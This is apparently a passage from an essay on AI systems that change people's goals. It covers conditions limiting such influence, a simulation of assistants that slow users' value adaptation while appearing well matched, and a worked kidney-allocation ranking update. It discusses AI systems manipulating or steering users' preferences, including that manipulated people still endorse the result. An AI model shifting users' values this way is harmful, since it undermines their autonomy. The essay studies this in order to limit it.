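This model separates a person's beliefs from their goals, which a Dynamic Reward MDP combines into a single cognitive state. It also separates the system's choices from the designers'. For example, if a committee's view of fairness depends on which draft ranking it sees first, the order of the drafts belongs to *m*, and the designers are responsible for it.

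The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it has to estimate, subject to five conditions:

1. **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't create too much conflict between what the person wants now and their deeper commitments.
2. **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still support what happened when they look back at the end.
3. **Bounded influence:** their preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
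4. **Epistemic integrity:** the system shouldn't increase factual errors that affect what they want.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest of these to measure. Suppose a patient thinks there is an 80% chance of a kidney offer this year, and none comes. The squared error of that forecast is 0.8² = 0.64. If the tool's explanation had lowered the patient's estimate to 40%, the error would have been 0.16. Across many patients, researchers could check whether the tool makes such forecasts more or less accurate. This wouldn't work for disagreements about values, which the condition deliberately excludes.

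Researchers could estimate the system's influence by randomly assigning people to either the system or the baseline. That would reveal the average effect, but not what any one person would otherwise have wanted. The proposed formula adds up the difference from the baseline at every step, so a lasting change keeps adding to the total. If the system permanently raises the weight people give to waiting time by 0.05, the total reaches 1.0 after 20 steps and keeps growing. Eventually, even a small change that everyone welcomes would exceed any fixed limit. A second limit is meant to control the speed of change, but as written it restricts how far people can be from the baseline at any moment, however slowly they got there.

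The other three conditions are harder to measure. Researchers could ask people whether they endorse what happened, but people who had been successfully manipulated would also say yes. To check for inner coherence, researchers would need a separate measure of each layer of preferences and a way to compare them. *Constructive Alignment* gives no formula for the fifth condition. It describes its model as a sketch and leaves the measures, baselines and limits as open questions. Nobody has tested the model. One practical suggestion is to increase the requirements with a system's influence, so a ranking that patients never talk to would need fewer checks than a chatbot they talk to every day.

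### When an assistant matches its user too well

A system can also hold people back by updating its model of their goals too slowly. Tomašev and colleagues explore this in a simulation of 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. The simulation represents each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space, with 40 dimensions common to everyone and 20 specific to a group.

In the model, people move towards the values that best suit current conditions, while their assistants pull them back towards their past values. The better an assistant's estimate matches a person's current values, the more the person uses the assistant. The results come from equations and simulations, not data about real users.

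If social conditions drift steadily in one direction, the assistant's influence doubles the lag of one person with the model's default settings from 0.04 to 0.08, and influence five times as strong raises it to 0.24. But the distance between the person and the assistant's estimate is 0.02 however strong the influence is. A company that only checked whether its assistants matched their users would see nothing wrong while those users fell further behind. This is another case of the trust trap, since the users would keep using the assistant more than 99% of the time, according to the model's formula.

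After a sudden change in conditions, people take longer to adapt when their assistants have more influence. The delay is longest when the assistants are also slow to update. If institutions follow people's values, the institutions also adapt more slowly, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation.

One of the two remedies they consider is to reduce the assistant's influence whenever a person's values don't suit current conditions. This would require measuring which values suit those conditions. Nobody has a way to do that, and a company that claimed to have one would be judging its users' values.

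The other remedy is to update the assistant's estimate faster, which is more practical but makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. If the assistant moves its estimate 10% of the way towards each new answer, it stays about ten rounds behind a steady change but removes 77% of the random variation in people's answers. If it moves halfway each time, it stays two rounds behind but removes only 42%. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that rapid adjustment could cause undesirable swings.

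### One update to the kidney tool

Suppose the imagined kidney tool scores patients by adding the years of life they would gain to the years since a hospital put them on the waiting list. A committee made up half of patients approved this rule. Every six months, a panel of 400 patients, relatives, surgeons and members of the public judges the same 60 pairs of imaginary patients. The numbers that follow are invented.

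In one pair, one patient has waited longer and the other would gain more years of life. In March, 200 people choose the patient who has waited longer, and in September 240 do. The increase prompts a review, but the tool keeps using the approved rule.

First, the staff check whether the shift is noise. 100 people have switched towards the longer wait and 60 away from it. If people were only wavering, about as many would switch each way, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 500 times. But with 60 pairs, there is roughly an 11% chance that at least one would look this uneven by chance. The staff therefore wait for the next round, when they also reword the question and swap the patients' positions, and they find that the shift is still there.

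They also check whether the tool caused the shift. At the start, they randomly chose half the panel not to see the tool's published explanations. Both halves have shifted by about the same amount, so the explanations probably didn't cause it.

The staff then show people their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. Most stand by the later answer, explaining that they have since learned that some patients spend years on dialysis before a hospital lists them. They still want waits to be fair, but they now understand the problem differently. A system that only adjusted its weights to fit the new answers would have missed this.

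The staff prepare two alternatives to the current rule and run all three on past cases. These three patients show how they differ:

| Patient | Current rule | Give waiting 1.5 times the weight | Count the wait from the start of dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gains 20 years, listed 2 years ago, on dialysis for 2 | **22** | 23 | 22 |
| B: gains 11 years, listed 9 years ago, on dialysis for 12 | 20 | 24.5 | **23** |
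| C: gains 12 years, listed 9 years ago, on dialysis for 9 | 21 | **25.5** | 21 |

Increasing the weight puts patient C first, although C was listed as soon as dialysis began. Counting from the start of dialysis puts patient B first and includes B's extra three years, which the current rule ignores. Most of the panel prefer the second option.

The committee asks for objections before it decides. A patient who joined the list before needing dialysis points out that the new rule would erase the time they have already waited. The committee agrees and approves a version that counts waiting time from the day a patient joined the list or started dialysis, whichever came first.

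The staff then add an entry to the tool's goal record. The entry contains the old and new rules, the panel's answers and reasons, the objection and how the committee dealt with it, who voted for the change, and the date of the next review. A programmer changes the rule, tests it on past cases and keeps the old version in case the committee needs to restore it. If the tool had learned its ranking through training, the developers would also have to retrain it and check that its rankings followed the new rule.

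### What it costs to keep goals open

This process takes a lot of time. If each session lasts 20 minutes, the panel spends about 267 hours a year answering questions, not counting meetings. With a personal assistant, one user has to answer everything. Molinaro and colleagues note that people value having an active role in setting their goals at work but may not regularly reflect on their priorities. People also readily approve requests without reading them, so an assistant should probably ask rarely, and only about changes that matter.

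**Privacy** is harder to protect when a system records why people want things. Alice's record would include her health problems and the foods she finds hard to resist. A goal record at work might reveal that someone plans to quit. Deleting old entries would protect people, but it would also destroy any evidence that a system had changed their goals. As a compromise, Alice could keep the history herself and let the assistant see only her current goals.

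**Steering** is possible even when people have the final say, because somebody chooses the options. If the staff had offered the panel only different weights for waiting time, the panel might have approved one and left the real problem in place. Zhu and colleagues recommend presenting the choice in contrasting ways and letting people reject every option. It would also help if people wrote down their own goals before seeing an AI's suggestions, which can narrow what they think of.

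**Instability** is a particular problem for a ranking, because every change moves down some patients who may have planned their lives around their place. The committee could make changes only at scheduled reviews, and only if a shift has lasted two rounds, with exceptions for errors and legal problems. The tool might then take a year or more to respond to a real change. That delay would be pointless for John's exercise schedule, which he can change back tomorrow if he doesn't like swimming.
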